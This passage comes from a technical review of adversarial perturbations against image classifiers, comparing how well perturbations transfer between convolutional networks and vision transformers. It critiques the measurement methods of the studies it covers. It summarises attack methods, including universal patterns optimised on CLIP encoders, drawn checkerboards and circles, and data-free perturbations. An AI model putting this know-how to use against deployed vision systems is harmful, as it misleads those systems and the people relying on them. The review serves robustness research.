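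The perturbations fooled the DenseNets on 5% to 9% of the images these models had first labelled correctly, and the ViTs on 7% to 10%. The averages over all combinations were 7.0% for the DenseNets and 8.2% for the ViTs, so the perturbations transferred slightly more often from a CNN to a ViT than between two CNNs.

The ViTs were weaker networks to begin with, so this result probably doesn't mean that a ResNet-18 resembles a ViT more than it resembles a DenseNet. For two of the training methods, attacks made directly on the target succeeded about 30% of the time on the ViT and 20% on the DenseNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the ViTs' weakness to training from scratch on a small dataset and to noisy gradients. Adversarial training also removes much of the sensitivity that ordinary attacks exploit, so these low rates are weak evidence about transfer between ordinary networks.

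### Errors that were there before the attack

Wei and colleagues excluded images that the target model had already misclassified before the attack. Including such images raises the success rate without any change in the perturbation.

Suppose that a perturbation fools two targets equally well, on 10% of the photographs that each first labels correctly. Target A labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and target B labels 700 correctly. The perturbation changes 90 correct labels for A and 70 for B. If the initial errors remain errors, A mislabels 100 + 90 = 190 perturbed photographs and B mislabels 300 + 70 = 370. The reported success rates are 19% and 37%, although the perturbation worked equally well on both. In general, if e is the initial error rate and s is the true success rate, the inflated rate is

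r = e + (1 − e)·s

so an experimenter who knows e can recover s as (r − e)/(1 − e).

Wang and colleagues' success rate includes photographs that the target network mislabels even without a perturbation. Against one target, an adversarially trained network, nearly every weak attack has a success rate of about 40%, while attacks that must produce a chosen label almost never succeed. This network most likely mislabels nearly 40% of the photographs before any attack.

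The effect on the four ordinary transformers is smaller. Perturbations seldom correct an error, so the success rate of the weakest attack on each target is a rough upper limit for its initial error rate: 7.5% for the ViT, 11.7% for PiT, 8.4% for Swin and 14.4% for Visformer. Even with the full correction, the attack made on four CNNs together succeeds against these transformers on at least 27%, 46%, 62% and 62% of the correctly labelled photographs, in the same order. The gap between the ViT and the others is real, but Visformer's small lead over Swin before the correction could come from counting initial errors as successes.

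The same problem probably dominates *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a study of medical images by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026). They tested four CNNs and three transformers on tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They tried each perturbation only on networks of the same family as the one it was made for, so their results can't show whether CNNs and transformers share weaknesses. Average success rates ranged from 72% to 82% between different CNNs and from 91% to 93% between different transformers. Curl and colleagues suggest that attention-based networks converge on similar weaknesses.

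Even the rates within each family are doubtful. Curl and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. A network that guesses at random among nine tissue types would be wrong 89% of the time without an attack. The rates also hardly changed with the budget. When the L-infinity limit rose from 2 to 32, the average rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for CNNs and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Most of these errors were probably present before the attack, since a 16-fold increase in perturbation size should otherwise have raised the rates much more.

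Studies have avoided this inflation in several ways. Mahmood and colleagues used only photographs that both networks in a pair had labelled correctly. Cao and colleagues used the same test set for every pair, made up of 1,000 photographs on which all their source and target networks were almost perfect. Such photographs tend to be easy to classify, however, so changing their labels may take a stronger perturbation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported accuracy before and after the attack. The drop in accuracy excludes the initial errors, but it undercounts the photographs that the perturbation spoils if it also happens to correct others.

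### Preprocessing and pretraining

Two networks may also receive different versions of the same perturbation if their input sizes differ. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L/16, transformers with the same design but different input sizes. Perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled the 224-by-224-pixel version on 89.1% of photographs, but the 512-by-512 version on only 39.6%.

Resizing is one plausible cause. When a photograph is enlarged from 224 to 512 pixels across, each 16-pixel-wide patch covers a width of only seven original pixels, and the enlargement smooths the perturbation. A pattern that fitted the source model's patches no longer fits the target's. The two versions also have different fine-tuned weights, so input size may not explain the whole drop. Still, the loss of 50 percentage points is larger than many reported gaps between families. A test across families therefore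 needs a common image size, or at least a second target of the same family at the new size.

Normalisation rescales pixel values differently for different networks, which can change a perturbation's strength. An L-infinity budget of 16 is a change of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. This becomes 0.125 for a network that takes values from −1 to 1, and 0.28 for one whose inputs are divided by a typical standard deviation of 0.225. Copying a perturbation between these two networks without converting the units makes it more than twice as strong or less than half as strong, depending on the direction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoided this by converting their budget for each network. Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed photographs as ordinary image files before testing them, which also removes fractional pixel values that no real image could contain.

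Pretraining is harder to equalise. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, the BiT models and the ViTs had both been pretrained on a large image collection, but BiT perturbations fooled the ViTs less often than ResNet perturbations did, so shared pretraining was evidently not enough to produce transfer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found no consistent effect from increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million, although their budget may have been too small to reveal one.

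### How much comes from the training recipe

The training recipe includes the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and any augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts). Newer designs usually come with newer recipes, so two published networks often differ in recipe as well as design. Wang and colleagues note that the latest ResNet weights in a widely used software library were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the older ones. An attack's success rate on ResNet-50 therefore depends on which weights the experimenter downloaded.

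In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) write that early work found ordinary ViTs more robust than ResNets to L-infinity perturbations. Bai and colleagues (2021) then reported that such differences may disappear when both architectures are trained similarly or adversarially. Croce and Hein tested Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained models under an L-infinity perturbation of 4, and accuracy was 36.7% for the ResNet-50 and 35.6% for the DeiT.

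Croce and Hein kept the training recipe fixed and changed a ResNet-50, one component at a time, into ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows features from transformers. The new components included a patch stem, a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches; GELU, a smooth replacement for ReLU; and depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. They also trained three of the networks with a longer recipe. The table gives accuracy under an L-infinity change of 4.

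| Network | Short recipe (16 passes) | Long recipe (100 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 29.6% | 36.7% |
| The same with a patch stem and depth-wise convolutions | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 46.2% |

The longer recipe, which also used stronger attacks during training, added 7 to 9 percentage points to an unchanged architecture. The new components added 5 to 7 points under a fixed recipe, and the full conversion to ConvNeXt added 8 to 10. The gap between a ResNet trained with the short recipe and a ConvNeXt trained with the long one would be almost 17 points, and roughly half of it would come from the recipe.

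These figures come from direct attacks on adversarially trained networks, so they do not measure how much recipes affect transfer. They do show that "CNN" and "transformer" are coarse labels for the properties that matter. The patch stem alone raised the ResNet's accuracy under L2 perturbations from 16.7% to 35.4%, but barely changed its accuracy under L-infinity perturbations.

The patch stem may also help explain why plain attacks transfer poorly. Bhojanapalli and colleagues noticed that perturbations made for ViTs line up with the patch borders, while those made for ResNets do not. Croce and Hein found the same grid in perturbations for several ordinarily trained networks that cut the image into patches, most strongly for DeiT. A CNN with a patch stem would therefore be a useful extra target. If perturbations from a ViT fooled it much more often than they fooled an ordinary ResNet trained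 with the same recipe, the way the network cuts up the image would matter more for transfer than attention does.

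## Universal perturbations tested on both families

Tests that cover both families have used perturbations computed from trained networks, not class means or principal components. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran an early test, in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, with two ViTs, four ResNets and two MLP-Mixers. (An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches like a ViT, but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention.) The team computed one universal perturbation on each network, with an L-infinity budget of 10, and tested it on all eight.

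The patterns worked about equally well for both families on their own source networks, with success rates of 85% to 94%. Transfer to other networks was much less even. Benz and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, and the two ViTs mislabelled 9% and 11% of the photographs before any attack. The last column of the table corrects for these initial errors.

| Source and target | Reported success, average | Without initial errors, average (range) |
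|---|---|---|
| ResNet to another ResNet | 55% | 51% (36–63%) |
| ViT to the other ViT | 37% | 30% (25–36%) |
| ViT to a ResNet | 36% | 30% (18–37%) |
| ResNet to a ViT | 12% | 2% (1–5%) |

A pattern made for one ViT fooled ResNets as often as it fooled the other ViT, but a pattern made for a ResNet had almost no effect on a ViT. All these networks were trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so shared data cannot explain why transfer worked in only one direction. Perturbations made for single images showed a similar but milder imbalance. The ResNets may also be easier to fool with any strong pattern, but the comparison includes no random or drawn patterns to test this.

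Another possible explanation is that CNNs rely more on fine detail than ViTs do. When Benz and colleagues blurred the photographs by removing their high frequencies, the CNNs lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. A ResNet's pattern may consist mostly of fine texture that a ViT makes little use of, while a ViT's pattern may contain coarser structure that both families use. Filtering the patterns before adding them to photographs could test this. The networks also differed in their pretraining, and Benz and colleagues warn that ruling out causes other than architecture is nearly impossible with public models.

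The results for the MLP-Mixers are harder to believe. Every pattern from every other network made them misclassify 95% to 97% of photographs. Single-image perturbations from the ResNets reached only 24% to 36%, even with a larger budget of 16. Benz and colleagues offer no explanation. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) used a strong attack from a CNN at the same budget of 10 and fooled a Mixer on 32% of photographs. The two tests may have used different Mixer weights, but a fault in how the earlier test prepared its images would also produce uniformly high error rates.

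### One pair of images, three kinds of perturbation

Benz and colleagues also trained three small networks (a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network), each with just under five million parameters, on only two images. One image showed a vertical black stripe on grey, and the other showed a horizontal one. The team then attacked each image separately, so the perturbations were not universal.

The CNN's perturbation had stripes of the opposite class repeated all over the image. The CNN slides its filters across the image and detects a stripe anywhere, so an attacker can add evidence for the wrong class at many positions at once. The fully connected network's perturbation had one stripe, in the centre, because the network had only learned about stripes there. The ViT's consisted of square patches, probably because the ViT divides the image into patches. The universal perturbations that the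 team computed on ViTs and Mixers for real photographs also had a grid of tiles.

With one image per class, the difference between the class means is one image minus the other, a light stripe crossing a dark one. Adding this difference to the first image turns it into the second, so it must fool any network that classifies both correctly. The three networks therefore share an adversarial direction that comes from the data, but the attacks found a different perturbation for each network, mostly shorter than the difference between the images. The CNN's was the shortest, with an L2 length of 12.6 under one attack, against 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. A second attack found a perturbation of length 60.0 for the ViT. Both attacks search for the shortest perturbation that works, so at least one of them missed it by a wide margin on the ViT, and the lengths are only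 rough guides.

### Adding a dataset's mean and spread

If the statistics of a dataset help to determine an adversarial direction, supplying them to an attack should strengthen the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) allows a crude test of this because it uses GD-UAP, a method that computes a pattern to increase the activity in a network's layers until it overwhelms the response to the photograph. One version of GD-UAP uses no images, another uses the mean and standard deviation of the dataset's pixel values, and a third uses a small sample of the dataset's photographs.

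Most of the networks had learned from unlabelled photographs (self-supervised learning), with a final layer trained on labels. DINO and MoCo v3 are two such training methods, and each has a published ResNet and published ViTs trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after the attack, as reported in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. Lower accuracy means a stronger pattern.

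| Network | No attack | No data | Mean and deviation | Small sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet | 75% | 27% | 50% | 26% |
| MoCo v3, ResNet | 75% | 44% | 54% | 35% |
| DINO, small ViT | 77% | 7% | 64% | 53% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 78% | 43% | 68% | 64% |
| MoCo v3, small ViT | 73% | 1% | 29% | 2% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 77% | 53% | 57% | 16% |
| DINOv2, small ViT | 81% | 14% | 0.1% | 3% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 84% | 75% | 35% | 52% |
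| MAE, ViT | 84% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Average of eight ResNets | 73% | 35% | 57% | 32% |
| Average of the seven ViTs | 79% | 39% | 47% | 38% |

Adding the mean and standard deviation usually made the attack worse. It raised the accuracy that survived by an average of 21 percentage points on the ResNets and 9 on the ViTs. All eight ResNets moved in the same direction, but the ViTs ranged from a loss of 40 points to a gain of 57. The two on which the added statistics strengthened the attack were the DINOv2 models, which come from a training collection of more than 140 million images. (One of the supplement's tables swaps two figures for the MoCo v3 ResNet, but its other tables, and the results after shorter training, support the order given here.)

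The small sample strengthened the attack slightly on the ResNets and, on average, hardly at all on the ViTs. But its effect varied widely among the ViTs, strengthening the attack by 37 points on the MoCo v3 ViT-B and weakening it by 46 points on the small DINO ViT. With only one figure for each network and version, we cannot tell how much of this variation would remain with a different random start.

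These results are evidence against the expectation that any information about a dataset makes a pattern more harmful. But a mean and a standard deviation contain no information about classes, edges or textures, so they are much cruder statistics than a class mean or a principal component. Çağatan and colleagues also appear to have computed each pattern on the network they then attacked, so the comparison measures how much the statistics help an attack that already has full access to its target, not whether the pattern transfers between a ResNet and a ViT.

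Two other methods in the same tables seem to have failed on ViTs for technical reasons. FFF, the predecessor of GD-UAP, cut the ResNets' average accuracy from 73% to between 36% and 56%, but every version lowered the accuracy of six of the seven ViTs by less than two points. FFF uses the logarithm of average activity, which the team had to adapt because units in ViTs can give negative outputs. The singular-vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets left all seven ViTs with an accuracy of exactly 0.10%, the same as a network that gives every photograph the same one of 1,000 labels. Since Kuvshinova and colleagues had fooled ViTs on only 26% to 31% of photographs with such patterns, a numerical fault is a likelier explanation than a successful attack.

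Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight ResNets on other image collections and attacked them again. The networks that had lost the most accuracy to universal perturbations on ImageNet still lost the most after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.93. For single-image attacks, the correlation was only 0.36. Eight networks are a small sample, but the result suggests that pretraining leaves a sensitivity to universal perturbations that fine-tuning does not remove.

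The training method also affects how much universal perturbations harm a network, even when the training images are the same. They reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the first version of MoCo by 77%, but reduced that of a network trained with its successor by only 39%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a small extra network that the later version uses during training.

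### Patterns made on many CLIP encoders

A perturbation that must fool many different networks at once can depend less on the quirks of any one of them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations on up to 64 CLIP models. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. It classifies a photograph by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a hen", whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

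Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern that makes the vector of a perturbed photograph as unlike the original's as possible, averaged over the encoders. Because computing this for every encoder at every step would be slow, the method uses a few encoders at a time. It keeps a running score of how well each one has resisted the pattern, and favours those that have resisted most or have rarely been used. Most of the encoders selected were ViTs, partly because the collection contains many of them and partly because they were harder to fool.

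The smallest set of source encoders was split evenly between convolutional networks (four ResNets and four ConvNeXts) and transformers (four ViT-Bs and four ViT-Ls). The sets of 32 and 64 were mostly ViTs. The targets were nine other CLIP encoders, two ResNets and seven ViTs. The L-infinity budget was 12, and success is the share of its original accuracy that a target loses under the perturbation. The table also includes some older universal attacks, which Huang and colleagues took from the original published code and which may not have used the same budget.

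| Source of the pattern | Success on ImageNet | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-152 classifier | 24% | 41% |
| Three CNN classifiers | 31% | 51% |
| One CLIP ResNet-101 | 18% | 24% |
| One CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40% | 52% |
| 16 CLIP encoders | 56% | 69% |
| 32 CLIP encoders | 63% | 74% |
| 64 CLIP encoders | 63% | 76% |

These averages combine the two families, but they still imply a minimum loss for the ViTs. Even if the pattern from 64 encoders had made the two ResNets lose all their accuracy on ImageNet, the seven ViTs must have lost an average of at least 53% of theirs for the overall figure to reach 63%. A single fixed pattern can therefore fool many ViTs that were not used to make it. However, much of this is transfer from ViTs to ViTs, because so many of the source encoders were ViTs.

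Using single sources, Huang and colleagues found the same imbalance as Benz and colleagues. Patterns from CLIP ResNets did poorly against ViTs, while patterns from ViTs could transfer to ResNets. In the table, the same attack, applied to the same captioned photographs, was about twice as successful from a single CLIP ViT as from a single CLIP ResNet. Both sources are also among the nine targets, which may raise their averages a little. The imbalance therefore appears in networks trained on captions as well as in ordinary classifiers.

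The choice of photographs for the attack mattered little. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the average success rate of the pattern computed from 16 encoders fell only from 69% to 65%. The encoders' earlier training mattered more. The team also computed patterns from four CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on captioned satellite and aerial images, and these patterns resembled such images even when the attack used ImageNet photographs.

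The images used to train the source networks visibly affected the pooled direction, while the photographs used for pooling had little effect. The resemblance was judged by eye, and Huang and colleagues do not report whether the satellite patterns fool encoders trained on ordinary photographs, or whether patterns from a CNN and a ViT trained on satellite images look alike.

### The building-like patterns

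Most of the patterns from the ordinary CLIP encoders look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. Huang and colleagues suggest that this also reflects the pretraining data, and speculate that building-like patterns are especially harmful to encoders trained on large web collections. They acknowledge that the makers of these collections disclose little about the kinds of images in them.

The satellite result supports the idea that training images shape the pattern, but it isn't evidence that buildings are unusually common on the web or unusually effective as perturbations. The labels CLIP gives to perturbed photographs also suggest that the encoder isn't simply responding to the presence of a building. One widely used ViT labelled 88% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99% of those from CIFAR-100 "ray". Its most frequent label was "cheese factory" on a dataset of places and the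 warning for ice on traffic signs. On ImageNet, it gave no label to more than 18% of the perturbed images.

A more modest explanation is that people see buildings in any dense arrangement of straight edges and repeated rectangles. Khrulkov and Oseledets had already suggested that false edges disrupt CNNs of any design, and the patch grid could encourage rectangles in patterns from ViTs. Testing the speculation would require training encoders on the same collection with and without its pictures of buildings, then comparing both the patterns and their success rates. Huang and colleagues found that the patterns became clearer as the number of source encoders grew and the attack became more successful, which suggests that the visible structure is not an accident of one network.

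Adversarial training can make a network that handles photographs well more resistant to such patterns. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training against L-infinity changes of only 2. The universal pattern, with an L-infinity limit of 12, removed on average 13% of one encoder's accuracy and 7% of the other's. A pattern with an L2 penalty instead of that limit still removed 58% and 27%, so the protection depended on the kind of perturbation.

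### One CLIP source and one chosen label

Most universal perturbations only have to produce some wrong label, which a strong texture could do by hiding what is in the photograph. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder task, which was to find one pattern that makes different classifiers give nearly every photograph the same chosen label. They computed the pattern using only one CLIP model, with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. For ImageNet classifiers, they used photographs from a larger collection after removing all the classes that the classifiers had learned.

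For each photograph x with pattern δ, the method compares two changes in CLIP's vectors,

E_image(x + δ) − E_image(x) and E_text(chosen label) − E_text(the photograph's own label)

The method adjusts δ until the change in the image vector points in the same direction as the change in the text vector, and away from those of the other labels. Subtracting the original vectors removes quirks shared by the whole collection, such as a slight blue tint. The method also randomly rotates, shifts and partly covers the perturbed photographs so that the pattern cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

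Xu and colleagues compare the result with CleanSheet, a universal attack derived from small CNNs trained on the same data as the target model. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that received the chosen label.

| Target | CLIP source | CleanSheet, small CNNs as sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77% | 63% |
| VGG | 66% | 67% |
| MobileNet | 85% | 65% |
| ShuffleNet | 75% | 52% |
| DenseNet | 80% | 70% |
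| ViT | 63% | 25% |
| Swin | 41% | 28% |

The CLIP pattern averages 77% over the five kinds of CNN and 52% over the two kinds of transformer, while CleanSheet averages 64% and 26%. A ViT source again transfers well to both families, and CNN sources do much better on other CNNs than on transformers. The chosen label was among Swin's five most likely labels for 99.7% of photographs, so the pattern pushed nearly all of them toward that label, even where another label came first.

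With 1,000 possible labels, general disruption would very seldom produce the chosen one, so both families must be responding to something in the pattern that is specific to that class. This is better evidence of a shared class-specific feature than an ordinary fooling rate, but the L-infinity budget was 32, more than three times that of Benz and colleagues. In a test with ten volunteers, patterns of this strength were largely visible, although people could still name most of the original objects. If the pattern contains a faint but recognisable texture of the chosen class, a network that outputs that class is detecting something actually present in the image.

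Xu and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10, where halving it to 16 reduced success from 96% to 71%. On these small images, transformers were more vulnerable than CNNs, the reverse of the order on ImageNet. Averaged over five chosen classes, the pattern succeeded on 98% of images for ViTs and 96% for Swin models, compared with 95% for ResNets and 90% for VGG networks. Xu and colleagues had briefly fine-tuned these transformers from pretrained weights but used ready-made CNNs. The lower rates for transformers on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to the particular models and task as to attention. At a budget of 16, the attack also misled several commercial image-search and image-description services, whose architectures are mostly unknown.

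### One CNN source and 41 targets

Nakka and Alahi used a CNN as the source and tested their attack on the widest range of targets. They noticed that earlier attacks on a middle layer of VGG-16 left the output of more than 80% of the layer's 512 channels almost unchanged. The few channels that changed strongly all respond to circular textures. Their method, NAT, trains for each channel a separate generator, which is a network that perturbs a photograph to change that channel's output as much as possible.

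They trained all 512 generators briefly, ranked them by how well their perturbations fooled a DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 in full. The L-infinity budget was 10. A generator can vary its pattern between photographs, so NAT is not strictly universal, although earlier generators of this kind produced nearly the same pattern for every image. The table gives average fooling rates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack with several patterns counts as successful if any of them changes the label.

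| Targets | Best earlier generator | NAT, one pattern | NAT, any of 10 | NAT, any of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 72% | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| 18 "hybrid or efficient" networks | 35% | 54% | 74% | 79% |
| 7 transformers | 19% | 25% | 45% | 54% |

The rates for several patterns overstate what the families share. A photograph close to a decision boundary may change its label under many different patterns, so even 40 unrelated patterns would together fool more photographs than any one of them alone. An attacker would also need up to 40 tries on the target. The figures to compare for the transfer of a single pattern are 84% and 25%.

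A single pattern fooled the two standard ViTs on 18% of photographs each, DeiT on 21%, Swin on 29% and DaViT on 32%. On the standard ViTs, NAT did no better than an older generator, which had reached 19% on each despite averaging only 65% on the CNNs. Attacking single channels evidently exploits more of what VGG-16 shares with other CNNs, but not more of what it shares with a standard ViT.

The middle group includes ConvNeXt, ConvMixer, RDNet and EfficientNet, which use convolutions without attention. One pattern fooled them on 51% to 76% of photographs. Counting them with the other CNNs lowers that family's average only from 84% to 80%, so the gap between the families does not depend on where they are placed. Among networks with both convolutions and attention, the rate was 92% for MobileViT, 71% for Visformer and 68% for LeViT. CrossViT, which is also in the middle group but relies mainly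 on attention, had a rate of 19%. These results are consistent with local convolutional layers making a network more vulnerable to a CNN's patterns, but the networks also differ in size and training. Convolutions also do not guarantee a high rate, since AlexNet, an old CNN, had a rate of 50%.

One of the 40 generators was the most successful on 23 of the 41 networks, which suggests that some patterns work on many networks. The earlier generators produced circular textures, which an attacker can draw without using a dataset.

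### Shared training images and labels

All 41 of Nakka and Alahi's ImageNet target networks were trained on the same photographs and the same 1,000 labels as the source network. Such overlap is typical. Jalwana and colleagues reviewed 18 attacks and found that the source and target networks had overlapping labels in all 18 and overlapping training images in 16. Successful transfer under these conditions may reflect peculiarities of ImageNet, such as its selection of dog breeds or the usual backgrounds of its objects.

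Jalwana and colleagues argue that two networks trained well on the same data represent the same distribution of images, even with different parameters, and so share weaknesses. By their argument, training on different images or classes would lead to different representations and less transfer. They state part of this as a lemma but support it only informally. Taken strictly, the argument implies good transfer between any accurate CNN and ViT trained on ImageNet, but the rates from ResNets to ViTs are only 1% to 5%, so shared data can help transfer but isn't enough to ensure it.

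To remove the overlap in training images, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million new images of ImageNet's classes from Flickr and Google. They trained source networks on cleaned subsets of these images, with 2, 14 or 25 classes, and then trained generators to produce perturbations that fool those networks. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet itself. With two-class sources, the perturbations lowered the targets' accuracy by an average of 11% to 21%, depending on the generator. Some transfer therefore still occurs when the source and target share no training images and the source has far fewer classes. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that tests overestimate transfer when the attacker has the target's data and knows its number of classes.

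Nakka and Alahi's sources and targets were all CNNs, so the experiment cannot show how much of the transfer between CNNs and ViTs depends on shared data. The new images also came from the same kind of websites as ImageNet's and showed the same kinds of object. In a second test, they moved further from ImageNet's labels by using their ImageNet generators against CNNs that distinguish bird species, aircraft models or car makes. Adding a single pattern to each photograph reduced average accuracy from 91% to 41%.

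The CLIP experiments come closer to testing the two families without a common dataset. Xu and colleagues computed their perturbation on photographs that excluded the target's classes, and their source model was trained on web captions, not ImageNet labels. But a collection of about two billion web images may well include ImageNet photographs or near copies of them, and it certainly includes the same kinds of object. Several of Huang and colleagues' target models were trained on the same web collections as some of the source models.

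The evidence supports only the claim that some patterns are effective against both families when the networks have learned from photographs like those people post on the web, not that these directions reflect vision in general. The patterns' change in appearance after fine-tuning on satellite images suggests that they would differ for networks trained on other kinds of images. A direct test would compute a pattern on a CNN trained only on satellite images and try it on a ViT trained only on ordinary photographs, then repeat the test with the architectures swapped.

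## Controls: patterns made without any dataset

The universal perturbations tested on both convolutional and transformer classifiers came from networks trained on photographs. The tests seldom included the natural control, a pattern made without any dataset.

### Drawn patterns

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, added repeated lines and checkerboards to photographs at an L-infinity budget of 25.5. They tested the patterns on the same eight kinds of CNN that Li and colleagues had attacked with auto-encoders. In a second version, they first removed the photographs' fine detail with a Fourier filter. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight CNNs.

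| Pattern | Added to the photograph | Added after removing fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67% | 48% |
| Horizontal lines | 36% | 33% |
| Vertical lines | 32% | 28% |
| Checkerboard | 25% | 21% |

At the same budget, attacks using Li and colleagues' best auto-encoder reduced average accuracy to 31%, and attacks using a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million photographs reduced it to 36%. A plain checkerboard reduced it further than either, so the photographs were unnecessary at this budget. The checkerboard's effect varied widely between models, however, leaving MobileNet v2 with an accuracy of 2% and SENet with 51%.

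In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a training-free method that replaces a photograph's fine detail with tiled circles. Its average success rate against ten CNNs was 98.1% at the same budget. All ten had labelled every test photograph correctly before the attack, so initial errors do not inflate the figure. At a budget of 16, the average fell to 88.7%, with a range from 70% to 98%. At 10, the usual budget for universal perturbations, the circles made nine CNNs that recognise bird species, car models or aircraft mislabel 39% of photographs.

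Most of this success comes from the circles and little from removing the photograph's detail. When Zhang and colleagues added the circles to unfiltered photographs at a budget of 16, the rate was still 84.7%. Repeating the circles mattered more, as one large set reached 65% and a grid of 36 small sets reached 89%. In a simpler test, noise with one random value per row of pixels worked better than noise that varied from pixel to pixel.

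Zhang and colleagues also replaced the circles with fine detail from four photographs, including ones of a robin and a terrier. The success rate was only 26% to 39%. Fine detail in a photograph is usually fainter than in black-and-white circles, so the photographs probably used less of the budget. The lower rate therefore may not mean that natural detail is less harmful than drawn detail.

The effect of a pattern drawn without data can still depend on what a network learned from data. "Shower curtain" was the most common wrong label for five of the ten CNNs and among the five most common for nine. It made up 76% of ResNet-152's errors. Many shower curtains in ImageNet have repeated circles, so the networks may have been recognising a real feature of that class. The circles therefore test whether an attacker needs a dataset to find a harmful direction, but not whether the network's sensitivity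 to that direction came from its training data.

Neither study tested a transformer. The closest evidence is in Nakka and Alahi's comparison, where the older generators' circular textures fooled standard ViTs on only 19% of photographs at a budget of 10. However, those textures came from a CNN.

### Patterns computed from a network without photographs

An attacker can also make patterns using a trained network but no photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did this with an algorithm that maximizes the difference between a network's outputs for the original and perturbed images. Patterns computed on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 10 fooled five CNNs on an average of 94% of new photographs. The average was 84% for patterns computed on artificial jigsaw images, which are smooth in places and mix several frequencies, and 61% for patterns computed on images of uniform noise.

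Because the algorithm and the networks stay the same, the difference of 10 percentage points between photographs and jigsaws is a fair estimate of what the photographs add. It ranged from 3 points for GoogLeNet to 25 for ResNet-152. The photographs also affect which errors occur. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that photographs from a single class worked almost as well as the full collection, but changing the class changed the label the network most often gave to perturbed images.

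Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use the pattern itself as a source of images. They had noticed that a network labelled one pattern "safe" but labelled pieces cut from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". At each step they add noise to the current pattern, cut ten random pieces from the result, enlarge them to full size, and rotate, rescale or shuffle each one. They then change the pattern to increase the activity it causes in the network's convolutional layers when added to these ten images. Images that the pattern barely affects are meant to count for more. (In the published formula this weight is inside a logarithm, where it cannot have that effect, so the program presumably differs.)

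The patterns made from five older CNNs fooled their source networks on an average of 90% of photographs. A pattern from ResNet-152 fooled the other four CNNs on 59% to 89% of photographs. In the supplement, Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with two newer source networks: ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, and DeiT3, a later version of the DeiT transformer. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Source | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older CNNs, average |
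|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results on DeiT3 to the method's design, which they and earlier researchers developed for CNNs. This is plausible, since the method sums activity over convolutional layers and an ordinary ViT has only one, the layer that turns patches into vectors. They also suggest that universal attacks inherently transfer poorly to ViTs, whether or not they use data. That goes too far, because seven ViTs lost at least 53% of their accuracy on average when tested with Huang and colleagues' patterns from 64 CLIP encoders.

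The DeiT3 pattern hardly affected DeiT3 itself but fooled the older CNNs on 43% of photographs. Those CNNs are evidently sensitive to many structured patterns, including some that barely affect a transformer. Benz and colleagues' finding that ViT patterns fool ResNets on 30% of photographs is therefore weak evidence of a shared vulnerability. The pattern from ConvNeXt-B transferred much better to older CNNs than to DeiT3. Patterns computed with photographs show the same gap between CNNs and transformers, so the gap does not depend on the attacker using a dataset.

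Another image-free method works directly from the weights. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, treat a network as alternating linear and nonlinear layers. Each linear layer enlarges some directions more than others, and its top singular vector is the direction it enlarges most. If δₖ is the perturbation when it reaches layer k, and vₖ is that layer's top singular vector, the method looks for the pixel pattern that

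maximises Σ |δₖ · vₖ|

subject to the L-infinity budget. When Yan and Tian used only half of a network's linear layers, the success rate fell by 4%.

Their theory requires nonlinear layers that never enlarge the difference between two inputs. ReLU and max pooling meet this condition, so the theory covers VGG, GoogLeNet and, according to Yan and Tian, ResNet. Attention fits less easily because it multiplies vectors computed from the same image by one another, which can enlarge a difference. For a convolutional layer, the singular vectors also have a simple form that does not depend on the training data.

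### Why convolutions are sensitive to waves

A wave here is a pattern of light and dark bands that repeats at a fixed distance. Its frequency is the number of repeats across the image. Any image is a sum of such waves, in which low-frequency waves form the broad shading and high-frequency waves form the fine detail.

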